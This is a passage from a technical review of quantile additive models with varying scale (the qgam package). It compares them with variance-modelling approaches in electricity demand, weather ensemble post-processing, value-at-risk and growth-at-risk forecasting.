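A forecaster who took quantiles directly from the Gaussian model would depend on it much more. Under the gamma noise described above, a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would put its 0.05-quantile so low that only 0.6% of outcomes fell below it. The quantile fit avoids this built-in error because it still minimises a close approximation to the pinball loss. If the curve is flexible enough and h shrinks as the sample grows, the fit approaches the true quantile even when the estimate of κ(x) remains wrong.

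Errors in κ(x) do affect how well the method works with limited data. According to the leading terms of the theory, an h that is 20% too high or too low still keeps more than 90% of the reduction in mean squared error from the best smoothing. An h that is half the best value keeps about 65%. The reduction disappears when h is 59% too high, and beyond that point the exact pinball loss would be more accurate. Overestimating the spread is therefore more harmful than underestimating it. A Gaussian model could overestimate the spread in a quiet region with a few outliers, because it estimates variance from squared residuals.

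The same threshold suggests that if a location-only fit uses a constant h suited to a given spread, smoothing does more harm than good in conditions where the spread is below about 63% of that level. This assumes that the fit estimates each condition separately from the same number of observations.

When the shape of the noise changes with x, even a perfect estimate of κ(x) gives imperfect weights. The package also uses one estimate of f and f′ for the whole data set. If demand is skewed upwards in summer and downwards in winter, the pooled residuals may look nearly symmetric, and the formula would give the wrong smoothness in both seasons.

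The credible intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because the method treats the estimates of σ(x), h*(x) and the penalties as known. Fasiolo and colleagues note this in the qgam paper and warn that the effect on coverage, which they had not studied, may not be negligible in small samples.

Separate quantile curves can cross, putting, for example, the 0.75-quantile above the 0.9-quantile. Estimating κ(x) doesn't prevent this, because the method doesn't constrain the curves relative to one another. In the motorcycle example, five fitted curves came within 0.15 units of acceleration of each other but did not cross in the range of the data.

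### The variance model in the software

To request a varying-scale fit, the user gives qgam a list of two formulas:

```r
qgam(list(demand ~ s(temperature) + s(hour), ~ s(temperature)),
     data = load, qu = 0.9)
```

The part before the comma describes the 0.9-quantile of demand as a smooth function of temperature plus a smooth function of the hour. The part after the comma has no outcome on the left and describes how the spread changes with temperature alone. If the user supplies only the quantile formula, qgam treats the variance as constant and produces a location-only fit.

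Before version 1.3, the package estimated the varying scale with an ELF density whose scale could depend on the covariates. Fasiolo and Griffiths explain that version 1.3 and later use the separate location-scale model instead. One estimate of κ(x) can now serve every quantile level.

Version 1.3 also introduced the automatic choice of smoothness. The old default was a tolerance of 0.05 for the error in coverage, and users can still set this tolerance by hand. By Fasiolo and colleagues' formula, a tolerance of 0.05 gives h = 0.09κ(x) at any sample size. For normal noise, τ = 0.9 and d = 10, this smooths less than the automatic choice below about 4,300 observations and more above that. A fixed tolerance also keeps the bias from shrinking as the sample grows.

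Fasiolo and colleagues released version 2.0.0 in April 2025 on CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, and it was still the latest version there in August 2026. Fasiolo (2026) also distributes a newer development version. The main addition in 2.0.0 is an option for large data sets, `discrete = TRUE`, which is off by default. Earlier versions had to store a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each coefficient. With 10 million observations and 100 coefficients, this matrix alone would take 8 gigabytes.

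The option avoids this by rounding the covariates to a limited set of values and storing the spline functions once for each value. If a million hourly records contain only a few hundred distinct rounded temperatures, the software needs only a few hundred rows for the temperature effect. It does not round the outcomes. According to the package's guide on CRAN, fitting the 0.1-quantile of 40,000 simulated observations with four smooth effects takes about 5 seconds and gives almost the same result as the much slower standard fit.

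That example has constant spread and a single formula, so it does not show how much time the option saves when the user also models the variance. Part of the package's source code, *I init gauss fit*, also applies the option to a Gaussian regression that provides starting values for the quantile fit, so it speeds up that step too.

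## How do varying-scale and location-only quantile fits compare in tests?

Letting the learning rate and loss smoothness vary with the spread makes credible intervals for a quantile much more reliable, but it hardly improves the quantile forecasts. Apart from the motorcycle data, the little direct evidence for this consists of two simulated examples and a forecasting test on electricity demand, all from qgam's developers.

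### Credible intervals in simulated data

The true quantile is unknown in real data, so checking how often credible intervals contain it requires simulated data. Fasiolo and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets of 2,000 observations each. The covariate x was uniform between −4 and 4. The outcome had a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided version of the normal, with location x + x², scale 1.5 + sin(2x) and shape 4, so the scale rises and falls several times between 0.5 and 2.5. They estimated the median and the 0.95-quantile of each data set with both varying-scale and location-only fits, and compared the coverage of 50%, 75% and 95% credible intervals with the nominal levels.

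The location-only intervals were unreliable even at the median, while the varying-scale intervals came much closer to nominal coverage. The paper shows coverage only in graphs, but we can roughly estimate the size of the effect from the large-sample formulas in earlier sections. If we ignore the smoothing and the wiggliness penalty, and use the constant learning rate that minimises qgam's calibration criterion, nominal 95% intervals would cover the true quantile more than 99.9% of the time where the scale is smallest, but only 87% where it is largest. For nominal 50% intervals, the figures are 76% and 40%. The formulas do not depend on τ, which explains why the median was affected too.

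Smoothing bias adds to the problem, especially at the 0.95-quantile. The varying-scale fit changed the learning rate and the smoothness together, so the simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The noise in this simulation is strongly skewed, although qgam estimates κ(x) with a Gaussian model. The results are therefore good evidence that the Gaussian model can work when the noise is not normal. However, the noise has the same shape at every x, as the location-scale model assumes, so the results provide no evidence about outcomes whose skewness changes with the conditions, such as wind power.

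The guide to the qgam package has a smaller example, a single data set of 2,000 normal outcomes whose standard deviation, 1.2 + sin(2x), ranges from 0.2 to 2.2. Location-only fits at five quantile levels were close to the true quantiles except at the 0.95 level, where the curve was too wiggly. The width of their credible intervals hardly changed with x. A varying-scale fit at the 0.95 level removed the excess wiggles, and its intervals widened and narrowed with the noise.

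One would expect a constant learning rate to produce a wiggly curve in noisy conditions. But the noise was symmetric, so the 0.05-quantile should have been about as vulnerable, and its curve fit well. Chance probably contributed to the bad fit at 0.95. Numerical failures, which the software warned of during the location-only fits, may also have contributed.

### Forecasting electricity demand

Fasiolo and colleagues then compared forecasts on three sets of demand data, from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014), the UK grid and the French grid. To limit computation, they used only the half-hour starting at 11:30 each day. They forecast 20 quantiles, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, for the next seven days, then refitted every model with the new data and forecast the following week.

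| Data | Full period | Test period | Effect of a varying scale on pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 | January 2005 – December 2011 | Last two years | Slight improvement |
| UK grid | January 2011 – June 2016 | Last two years | No improvement |
| French grid | January 2013 – December 2017 | Last year | Slight improvement |

Both versions of qgam had a lower pinball loss than a Gaussian additive model at most quantile levels. They were more accurate on every data set than the other two quantile methods tested, gradient boosting and a two-step method described below. On the UK data, all the quantile methods had difficulty improving on the Gaussian model around the 0.7-quantile, which Fasiolo and colleagues tentatively attribute to unusual temperatures in the winter of 2015/16.

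The paper plots these results as curves without standard errors, so it is hard to tell whether the slight improvements are more than chance. Tail quantiles are especially uncertain because only about 35 outcomes should exceed the 0.95-quantile in each two-year test, and about 16 in the French test.

It is also hard to interpret why the quantile fits did better than the Gaussian model, because the paper doesn't specify whether that model's variance could change with the covariates. If the variance was constant, the quantile fits may have done better because their spread could vary, because they did not assume a normal distribution, or for both reasons.

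Some features of the test may have reduced the benefit of a varying scale. Fasiolo and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, to keep weather forecast errors out of the comparison. In practice, temperature forecasts are more reliable in some conditions than in others, which would make demand forecasts more heteroscedastic. They also removed the days around Christmas and New Year from the UK and French data, and a month of summer from the French data, because forecasters adjust for these periods by hand. Demand behaves unusually during these periods, and its spread may differ too.

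The models also used the previous day's demand as a covariate. A forecaster would not know that value for most days of the coming week. If the test used the observed values, it was closer to day-ahead forecasting with weekly refitting than to week-ahead forecasting.

### A two-step rival with its own variance model

The two-step method has a strong record. Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec (2016), in *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load*, describe the approach with which they won both the load and the price track of the competition. Goude and Nedellec are also among the authors of qgam. The method combines additive models with linear quantile regression:

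1. Fit an additive model for mean demand.
2. Fit a second additive model to the squared residuals, to estimate the variance.
3. For each quantile level, fit a linear quantile regression that uses the estimated effects from both models as covariates.

Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec developed the method after running into numerical problems with nonlinear quantile regression in the R package quantreg, according to their 2015 slides, *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*.

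Here the variance estimate enters the formula for the quantile directly, whereas in qgam's varying-scale fit it only tunes the loss. The drawback is that the first two models fix the shape of every effect, and the quantile regression can only rescale and combine them. If temperature affects the 0.95-quantile in a way that it doesn't affect the mean or the variance, this method will miss it, while qgam estimates a separate temperature effect for each quantile.

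In Fasiolo and colleagues' test, even the location-only fit, which has no variance model, beat the two-step method. This suggests that being able to reshape the curve at each quantile mattered more on these data than explicitly estimating the variance.

Fasiolo and colleagues compared only the core method, for a single half-hour and with known temperatures, so the result doesn't show that qgam would have won the competition. The original entry also had to forecast temperature, and it used separate models for the first two days and for the rest of the month.

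### Why the intervals improve more than the forecasts

A location-only curve can move away from the centre where outcomes are more spread out. Changing the learning rate and smoothness can therefore improve its forecasts only by reducing estimation error, which is a small part of the pinball loss.

Consider a fit to n observations with d effective coefficients, and suppose for simplicity that the noise is normal with constant spread. On average, the variance of the fitted quantile is about (d/n)τ(1 − τ)/f². An error of δ adds ½fδ² to the expected loss, and the smallest possible loss is κφ(ξ), with f = φ(ξ)/κ. The estimation error therefore raises the expected loss by a fraction of about

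**dτ(1 − τ) / {2nφ(ξ)²}.**

The table applies this to 1,800 observations (about five years of daily data) and a curve with 30 effective coefficients. The last column shows the further increase if the variance of the estimates were 25% higher, which is how much equal weights raised it in the earlier example of two groups with the same quantile and standard deviations of 1 and 3.

| Quantile | Loss added by estimation error | Further loss if the variance is 25% higher |
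|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 11.6% | 2.9% |

Even with a threefold difference in spread, a location-only fit would thus lose less than 1% at the levels in the load test, while a constant-spread forecast would lose 28% at the 0.95-quantile. A flexible curve may lose less than the table implies, because it relies mostly on nearby observations, which tend to have a similar spread. Smoothing bias and a badly balanced wiggliness penalty can increase the loss, though.

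The learning rate affects credible intervals much more directly than it affects the pinball loss. More data do not correct the intervals' widths, whereas the whole contribution of estimation error to the pinball loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

A varying-scale fit is therefore likely to help only slightly when a utility uses the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles as a prediction interval for tomorrow's demand. It helps much more when an analyst wants to know how precisely the data determine the 0.95-quantile itself.

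The tests are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because Fasiolo and colleagues measured coverage only on simulated data and pinball loss only on real demand. The spread may also have varied less in the demand data than in the simulation. The table suggests that a varying scale would make more difference to forecasts with fewer observations or further into the tails, but the load test went no higher than the 0.95 quantile.

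### Computing time

On the GEFCom2014 training data, calibrating the learning rate took about 2 seconds for one quantile, including the constant-variance Gaussian fit. The location-scale model for varying-scale quantiles took about 20 seconds to fit, but the package needs to fit it only once for all quantiles.

If calibration takes equally long in both versions, a single quantile takes about 22 seconds with a varying scale and 2 without, and all 20 quantiles take about 60 and 40 seconds. The variance model therefore adds about 20 seconds in both cases, which is most of the run time for one quantile but only about a third of it for 20.

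Both versions were far faster than gradient boosting. Fasiolo and colleagues chose the number of boosting steps by cross-validation, and the best number ranged from about 550 near the 0.4-quantile to more than 5,400 near the 0.95-quantile. Since users don't know the best number in advance, they tried up to 10,000 steps, which took about 1,450 seconds per quantile, or roughly eight hours for all 20.

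Calibration takes longer with larger samples and more extreme quantiles. In a simulation with constant spread, it took 1.4 seconds at the median with 1,000 observations and 11 seconds with 10,000. At the 0.01-quantile, it took 3.5 and 20 seconds, respectively. Calibrating with the bootstrap took 9 to 18 times as long, and on the load data it gave exactly the same results as the sandwich method.

These times are for an early version of the package, so their ratios are more informative than the seconds. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) ruled out quantile additive models as too computationally demanding for the many complex fits they needed across 14 regions of Great Britain, even though Fasiolo is qgam's lead author. They instead fitted an additive model for the mean and then ran linear quantile regressions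 on its residuals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) uses a similar two-step approach, with quantile regressions that update as new data arrive.

### Evidence from other forecasters

Independent comparisons of varying-scale and location-only fits are hard to find, including in the 2025 and 2026 literature on load, wind, solar and price forecasting. Even the developers' demand example in the qgam paper, which uses data from 247 Sydney households, includes a variance model in every fit. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) compares quantile additive models only with other methods, such as random forests and gradient boosting.

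Solar and wind forecasting studies more often compare quantile regression with methods that assume a distribution. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes that quantile regression can be better calibrated when no standard distribution describes the outcome well. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) covers both approaches for solar power. Its quantile method also smooths the kink in the pinball loss, but the smoothing constant is only 10⁻⁸, so the bias that a varying h is meant to control is negligible.

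The closest recent evidence comes from forecasts that assume a normal distribution. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) forecasts French national demand 24 hours ahead. The first model had a fixed noise variance. TheKF researchers then let its error variance depend on temperature, cloud cover, time of year, holidays and the forecast itself, without changing the centre. The CRPS fell by only 1.2%, from 285 to 281 MW, but the pinball loss fell by 14% at the 0.01-quantile and 11% at the 0.99-quantile.

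These figures fit the earlier approximation for constant-spread forecasts, in which the relative excess loss is (ξ²/2) × Var{log κ(x)}. At the 0.01- and 0.99-quantiles, ξ²/2 is 2.7, so the tail results imply that log κ has a variance of about 0.05 to 0.06. The CRPS combines the losses at all levels, and for a normal distribution its factor is only ¼, which predicts an improvement of 1.1–1.5%, close to the reported figure. A forecaster who looked only at the CRPS could easily conclude that modelling the variance was not worth the effort.

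The choice of covariates for the variance also matters. De Vilmarest and colleagues combined demand forecasts based on three different weather forecasts, and tried using the disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Combining the forecasts and modelling the variance cut the loss at the 0.99-quantile by 11% compared with the fixed-variance model based on a single weather forecast. Adding the disagreement as a covariate increased the reduction to 17%.

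Browell and Fasiolo tested more extreme quantiles in forecasts of net-load, which is electricity consumption minus local generation such as rooftop solar. Linear quantile regression was not calibrated below the 0.01-quantile or above the 0.99-quantile in any of the 14 regions. They therefore replaced its tails with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, starting at the 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles in most regions. They fitted one version with a constant scale and another with a scale that depended on wind, sunshine and expected net-load.

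Both versions were calibrated, but the varying scale reduced the reserve power needed for a given level of risk. The reduction grew at more extreme levels, from 3.2% at the 0.25% level to 24.6% at the 0.01% level for upward reserve, and from 0.8% to 10.8% at the equivalent levels in the other tail for downward reserve. However, depending on the level, the varying-scale version required more upward reserve in 19–44% of half-hours, when the constant-scale version would have left the operator with more risk than intended.

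## How much has modelling the variance improved weather, market and economic forecasts?

In weather, market and economic forecasting, the alternative to a variance model is usually a constant-spread forecast or a quantile regression that doesn't estimate the variance. Forecasters rarely choose between a location-only and a varying-scale quantile fit. The variance model sets the width of these forecasts directly, whereas in qgam it only tunes the loss. A good variance model can therefore help more, and errors in the estimated variance do more harm.

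The gains differ a lot between fields. Letting the variance change greatly improved interval forecasts for the US economy, and methods that do this performed best in a long test on share returns. In an influential weather study, most of the improvement came from correcting the average width and the centre of the forecasts. Variance models and direct quantile regression have forecast the lower tail of economic growth about equally well.

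### Weather: using disagreement between simulations

Weather centres run ensembles, which are sets of simulations of the same period with different starting conditions or different models. The weather is usually harder to predict when the runs differ more, so their spread is a ready-made covariate for the variance. But forecast intervals taken directly from the runs are typically too narrow.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, correct this with a regression. Their forecast is a normal distribution with

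mean a + b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m and variance c + dS²,

where X₁ to X_m are the forecasts from the m runs and S² is the variance among them. The coefficient d measures how strongly the forecast error depends on the ensemble's spread. If d is zero, the result is a constant-spread forecast. With c = 4 and d = 0.5, a rise in S² from 2 to 8 would increase the forecast variance from 5 to 8. The ensemble's standard deviation would double, but the forecast's would grow by only 26%.

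The coefficients are chosen to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the previous 40 days of forecasts. Maximum likelihood, the more common choice, made the intervals too wide. For temperature, nominal 66.7% intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with the CRPS. The likelihood penalises the square of the standardised error, so a few large misses can inflate the estimated variance.

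The test used five-run ensemble forecasts of air pressure and temperature, made 48 hours ahead, for the North American Pacific Northwest on 39 days in spring 2000. If the outcome behaved like a sixth run, it would fall within the ensemble's range two-thirds of the time. Only 54% of pressure readings and 29% of temperature readings did. The regression's intervals covered 66% of pressure readings and 69% of temperature readings. Compared with the ensemble after a simple bias correction, the regression's CRPS was 16% lower for pressure and 15% lower for temperature.

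These gains are measured against an ensemble with the wrong average width, so they do not show how much it helps to follow the spread from day to day. The study had no fixed-variance version, but its published errors can be used to estimate roughly how one would have scored. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, a normal forecast with that fixed spread has an expected CRPS of σ/√π. The two middle rows of the table apply this formula, using the root-mean-square error of each forecast's centre as σ.

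| Forecast | CRPS, pressure (millibars) | CRPS, temperature (kelvins) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-corrected ensemble, measured | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| Same centre with a correct fixed spread, calculated | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Regression's centre with a correct fixed spread, calculated | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Full regression, measured | 1.39 | 1.61 |

By this estimate, modelling the changing variance improves pressure forecasts by about 1% and temperature forecasts by about 2%. Some of that improvement may come from the 40-day window, which lets c change with the season even when d is zero.

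The fitted coefficients also suggest a small effect. For pressure, d was negligible on most days. A variant without negative weights on the runs usually had a non-zero d, but its CRPS was practically the same, 1.389 compared with 1.393. On 25 May 2000, the five runs for Hope Airport in British Columbia covered a range of 13 millibars. Because the regression had estimated d as zero, this spread did not affect the width of the forecast interval, which was only 4.6 millibars. The interval still contained the outcome.

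The link between spread and error was weak in that period. Over the 40 days used to fit the Hope Airport forecast, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error was 0.11. From January to June as a whole it was 0.33, which is more useful than it looks, because squared errors are very noisy. Suppose errors are normal with a variance κ² that is a linear function of S², and let v be the variance of κ² divided by its squared mean. The correlation is then

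√{v/(2 + 3v)},

which can never exceed 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, even if the forecaster knows κ² exactly.

A correlation of 0.33 corresponds to v ≈ 0.32. If κ is roughly log-normal, the variance of log κ is then about 0.07. Under the earlier approximation for constant-spread forecasts, the excess loss from ignoring this variation is nearly 10% of the pinball loss at the 0.95-quantile and 19% at the 0.99-quantile, but less than 2% of the CRPS. With a correlation of 0.11, the excess is below 0.2% of the CRPS. As in the French demand test by De Vilmarest and colleagues, the CRPS reflects little of the benefit to tail forecasts.

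How useful the spread is also depends on the ensemble. Raftery (2005) notes that spread was only weakly related to forecast error in an earlier 15-run ensemble for short-range forecasts. In such cases the regression can fit a value of d close to zero, which makes it a fairly safe choice. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tried several ways of calibrating its ensemble for individual weather stations and found that this type of regression worked best for every variable. That comparison also measures the effect of the whole method, not of the spread alone.

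### Markets: updating the variance every day

Banks estimate how much they could lose by forecasting a lower quantile of their returns. Value-at-risk at the 1% level is the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The average daily return is close to zero and hard to predict, but large price movements tend to follow other large movements, so past returns contain much more information about the spread of future returns than about their average.

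The standard model for this is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity. Its most common form, GARCH(1,1), updates the variance with one line of arithmetic:

κ²_{t+1} = ω + a r_t² + b κ_t².

Here r_t is today's return minus its mean, κ_t² is the variance the model had forecast for today, and ω, a and b are constants estimated from past returns. The forecast variance rises after a large movement in either direction and then declines towards its long-run level, ω/(1 − a − b).

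Take ω = 0.02, a = 0.08 and b = 0.90, with returns in percent. The long-run variance is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so a typical day has a standard deviation of 1%. If the model had forecast a standard deviation of 1% for today and the market fell by 4%, the variance for tomorrow is

0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20,

which is a standard deviation of 1.48%. With normal noise, the 1% quantile moves from −2.33% to −3.45%. A bank that kept its forecast at −2.33% would have a 5.8% chance of a larger loss the next day, almost six times the intended risk. The effect fades slowly. Since a + b is 0.98, half of the extra variance should remain after about 34 trading days.

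With these coefficients, the variance of log κ is about 0.1. The best constant forecast of the 1% quantile would have a pinball loss roughly a quarter higher than the correct forecast, but the CRPS would be only 2–3% higher. Value-at-risk is therefore one of the best uses for a variance model, because the spread varies a lot and the forecaster needs an extreme quantile.

*Value-at-Risk Prediction* (Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella, 2006) compared many methods using more than 30 years of daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite share index. Most performed inadequately, although several were acceptable under the regulations of the time. The best method overall combined a heavy-tailed GARCH model with extreme value theory. A variant of filtered historical simulation and a new model based on mixtures of distributions with changing variance performed almost as well.

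The hybrid method, which performed best, and filtered historical simulation both follow the location-scale model. The forecaster divides each past return by its estimated standard deviation to get a standardised return, z. Filtered historical simulation takes the quantile of these past values, while the hybrid method fits a special model to their tail to estimate it. The forecaster then multiplies the quantile by tomorrow's standard deviation. If the 1% quantile of z were −2.6 instead of the normal −2.33, the forecast after the 4% fall would be −2.6 × 1.48% ≈ −3.8%.

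The comparison also included a direct alternative, conditional autoregressive value-at-risk (CAViaR), which applies an updating rule like GARCH's to the quantile itself. The forecaster estimates the rule by minimising the pinball loss and doesn't have to assume that different quantiles move together. Kuester and colleagues nevertheless found the CAViaR models inadequate, except for an extension of one of them, which did better than the others.

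This supports combining a changing variance with a realistic tail more than it supports GARCH in general. A GARCH model with normal noise can track volatility correctly and still underestimate rare losses. One share index also has only a limited number of crises, however long its history.

### The US economy: intervals that were too wide

Economic volatility can change for decades at a time. In the mid-1980s, US growth and inflation became much steadier, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A model that assumed constant variance and estimated it from data since the 1960s would have produced forecast intervals that were far too wide for the next 20 years.

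In *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Clark (2009) measured how much modelling the variance improved economic forecasts. He forecast gross domestic product (GDP) growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate (the main US policy interest rate) for each quarter from 1985 to the third quarter of 2008. For growth and inflation, the models used only the figures published at the time, not later revisions. He mainly used a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of linear equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables.

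He let the variance change through stochastic volatility, in which the logarithm of each variance takes a random step every quarter:

log κ²_t = log κ²_{t−1} + ν_t.

GARCH calculates the next variance exactly from past data. In a stochastic volatility model, the variance has its own random shocks ν_t, so the forecaster has to infer the variance from the size of recent errors. The variance moves in random steps and has no long-run level to return to, which suits a change as lasting as the Great Moderation.

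The table shows how often nominal 70% intervals, forecast one quarter ahead, contained the outcome. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest coverage rate among the four variables.

| Model | Constant variance | Changing variance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate equation for each variable | 86–95% | 65–73% |
| VAR fitted to the latest 20 years | 74–91% | 71–79% |

Intervals from a constant-variance VAR fitted to all data since 1961 covered 84–95% of outcomes. Dropping old data corrected part of the problem, and modelling the variance corrected most of the rest. With 95 quarters, the standard error of a coverage rate is about 5 percentage points, so the figures above 90% are too high to be due to chance. Among the forecasts with changing variance, only the intervals for the funds rate remained somewhat too wide.

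The advantage was clearest at short horizons. Clark also scored the whole forecast distribution for all four variables together, using a logarithmic score (lower is better). For the 20-year VAR, letting the variance change improved the score from 8.53 to 7.35 one quarter ahead and from 10.52 to 9.72 two quarters ahead. One year ahead, the score improved only from 10.37 to 10.02, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

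Modelling the variance also improved the centre of the forecasts. In the VARs fitted to all data since 1961, it lowered the root-mean-square error one quarter ahead by about 7% for GDP growth and 16% for the funds rate. A likely reason is that the model gives less weight to the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s when it estimates its coefficients. A varying learning rate makes a quantile fit more efficient in the same way.

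Another of Clark's results shows that coverage can be nearly right even when forecasts are biased. Two years ahead, 29.5% of outcomes for the funds rate fell outside a constant-variance VAR's nominal 70% interval, close to the intended 30%. But 27.3% fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it, because the forecasts were systematically too high. Clark thinks the interval was probably also too wide, which would have offset the bias's effect on coverage.

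The test period was mostly calm, so it mainly shows the harm of intervals that are too wide. It ended just as the financial crisis reached its worst phase. Policymakers have the harder task of recognising in advance when the risk of a recession has risen.

### Does the lower tail of growth need its own model?

Growth-at-risk is the 5th percentile of future GDP growth, given current conditions. The International Monetary Fund and other institutions use it to monitor how badly the economy might do. Forecasters usually estimate it with quantile regression, following Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019). *When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020) explains the procedure. It first relates several quantiles of future growth to current indicators, such as an index of financial stress. It then fits a distribution that can be skewed and heavy-tailed to the estimated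 quantiles.

The 2019 paper found that the lower quantiles of US growth vary with financial conditions, while the upper quantiles barely change. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in pooled data from 11 advanced economies, where the 5th percentile responded more to financial conditions than the median or the upper percentiles did.

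A variance model can produce this pattern if the mean moves at the same time, although a larger variance on its own pushes both tails outwards. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022) give a simple example in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*. Growth has a symmetric, normal distribution in both periods, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the first, and mean −2 and standard deviation 2 as the economy enters a recession. The 5th percentile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95th moves only from 1.65 to 1.29.

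In the location-scale model, μ_τ(x) = α(x) + κ(x)ξ, the 95th percentile stays fixed if the mean falls by 1.645 for every unit rise in the standard deviation, while the 5th percentile falls by 3.29. A change in only the lower tail is therefore not evidence of changing skewness. In US data, Carriero and colleagues estimate a correlation of −0.26 between the level of growth and its volatility, so growth does tend to be lower when volatility is higher.

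*Understanding Growth-at-Risk* describes the same pattern as switches between two regimes, one with high growth and low volatility and the other with low growth and high volatility. The probability of a switch depends on financial and economic conditions. Suppose growth has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2% in normal times, and a mean of −1% and a standard deviation of 4% in a recession. If the probability of a recession rises from 5% to 30%, the 5th percentile of growth drops from −0.9% to −4.9%, while the 95th barely changes, from 6.3% to 6.2%. The forecast distribution is skewed even though growth is symmetrically distributed within each regime. The two kinds of model can therefore produce forecasts with similar tails but different shapes in between.

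### Variance models against quantile regression

To test whether the simpler description is good enough for forecasting, Carriero and colleagues compared a VAR with stochastic volatility to quantile regression in the style of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone. The table gives the VAR's pinball loss for US growth divided by that of quantile regression, so a figure below 1 favours the VAR.

| Quantile and horizon | Forecasts for 1985–2019 | Forecasts for 1985–2021 |
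|---|---|---|
| 0.05, one quarter ahead | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.05, four quarters ahead | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 0.95, one quarter ahead | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 0.95, four quarters ahead | 0.88 | 0.60 |

None of the differences at the 0.05-quantile was statistically significant. At the 0.95-quantile, the variance model was significantly better in the period up to 2019. A more complex VAR, whose forecast distribution can be skewed, had no consistent advantage over the symmetric VAR.

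The figures that include 2020 and 2021 depend heavily on the pandemic. At the 0.05-quantile, the average loss of one-quarter-ahead quantile regression was 0.17 up to 2019 and 0.50 over the longer period, so the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021 account for about two-thirds of the longer period's total loss. The large gains at the 0.95-quantile in the longer period are not statistically significant because they come from so few observations.

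Quantile regression also produced an impossible forecast during the pandemic. For the fourth quarter of 2020, it put the 5th percentile of annualised growth at 13.5%, above the 95th percentile at −2.1%. One of the predictors was the previous quarter's growth, which had just swung from about −37% to 29%, far outside the range of earlier data. At the 95th percentile, its coefficient had changed from 0.45 to −0.44 within two quarters. The variance model forecast a range from −20.0% to 23.4%. That interval is too wide to be very informative, but its endpoints are in the right order, because quantiles of the form α(x) + κ(x)ξ cannot cross.

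The test compares whole forecasting systems. The VAR also used unemployment, inflation and the funds rate, and its prior pulled the coefficients towards simple values. When Carriero and colleagues replaced the financial stress index with a measure of market turbulence, the VARs forecast the tails better than quantile regression did. They take this as a sign that quantile regression is sensitive to which financial indicator it uses.

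Their results also cast some doubt on the pattern that started the debate. They compared how much the average growth rate in the worst 5% of the forecast distribution moved over time with how much the average in the best 5% did. With models fitted to the whole sample, the lower tail was 1.6 to 1.7 times as variable as the upper tail at the one-year horizon. When each forecast used only earlier data, the ratio was 1.4 for quantile regression and 0.8 for the variance model. One quarter ahead, the lower tail was slightly less variable than the upper tail for both models.

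Brownlees and Souza (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, using data from 24 countries. Quantile regressions performed about as well as standard volatility models such as GARCH(1,1), which were, if anything, more accurate. The quantile regressions used several recently proposed measures of risk, including the financial stress index. A GARCH(1,1) model updates its variance using only past errors in forecasting growth, so the extra indicators seem to have added little.

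### How much of the tail is predictable at all?

Two methods could tie because both work or because neither does, and Plagborg-Møller and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They applied the quantile regression approach to US growth from 1984 to 2019, using only earlier observations for each forecast. One version used past growth alone, another added an index of overall economic activity, and the last also included an index of purely financial information.

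No version gave useful advance warning of a recession. All assigned a low probability to the downturn that began in early 2008. The variance of the one-quarter-ahead forecasts rose around the crisis, but a few quarters too late, and not much above its level in the 1990s. Adding the financial index made almost no difference to the accuracy of the forecast distributions. In the first months of the pandemic, models with financial data showed the direction of the change earlier, though none came close to predicting its size.

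They then fitted a distribution whose location, scale and skewness could all depend on the same indicators, and calculated credible intervals for each feature over time. They estimated the mean fairly precisely, the standard deviation much less so, and the skewness less precisely still. The estimated probability of a recession varied considerably, but almost entirely because the mean moved. They found the same imprecision in 12 other countries. The tail is hard to estimate precisely because, with 177 quarters of US data, only about nine should fall below the true 5th percentile.

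These results weaken the case for modelling skewness more than the case for modelling variance. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues conclude from their forecasts that growth risk concerns the mean and possibly the volatility. A few of the 43 individual indicators they searched did predict volatility. For example, when the gap between interest rates on top-rated corporate bonds and government bonds was one standard deviation wider, growth was an estimated 16% more volatile, with a range of 10–30%.

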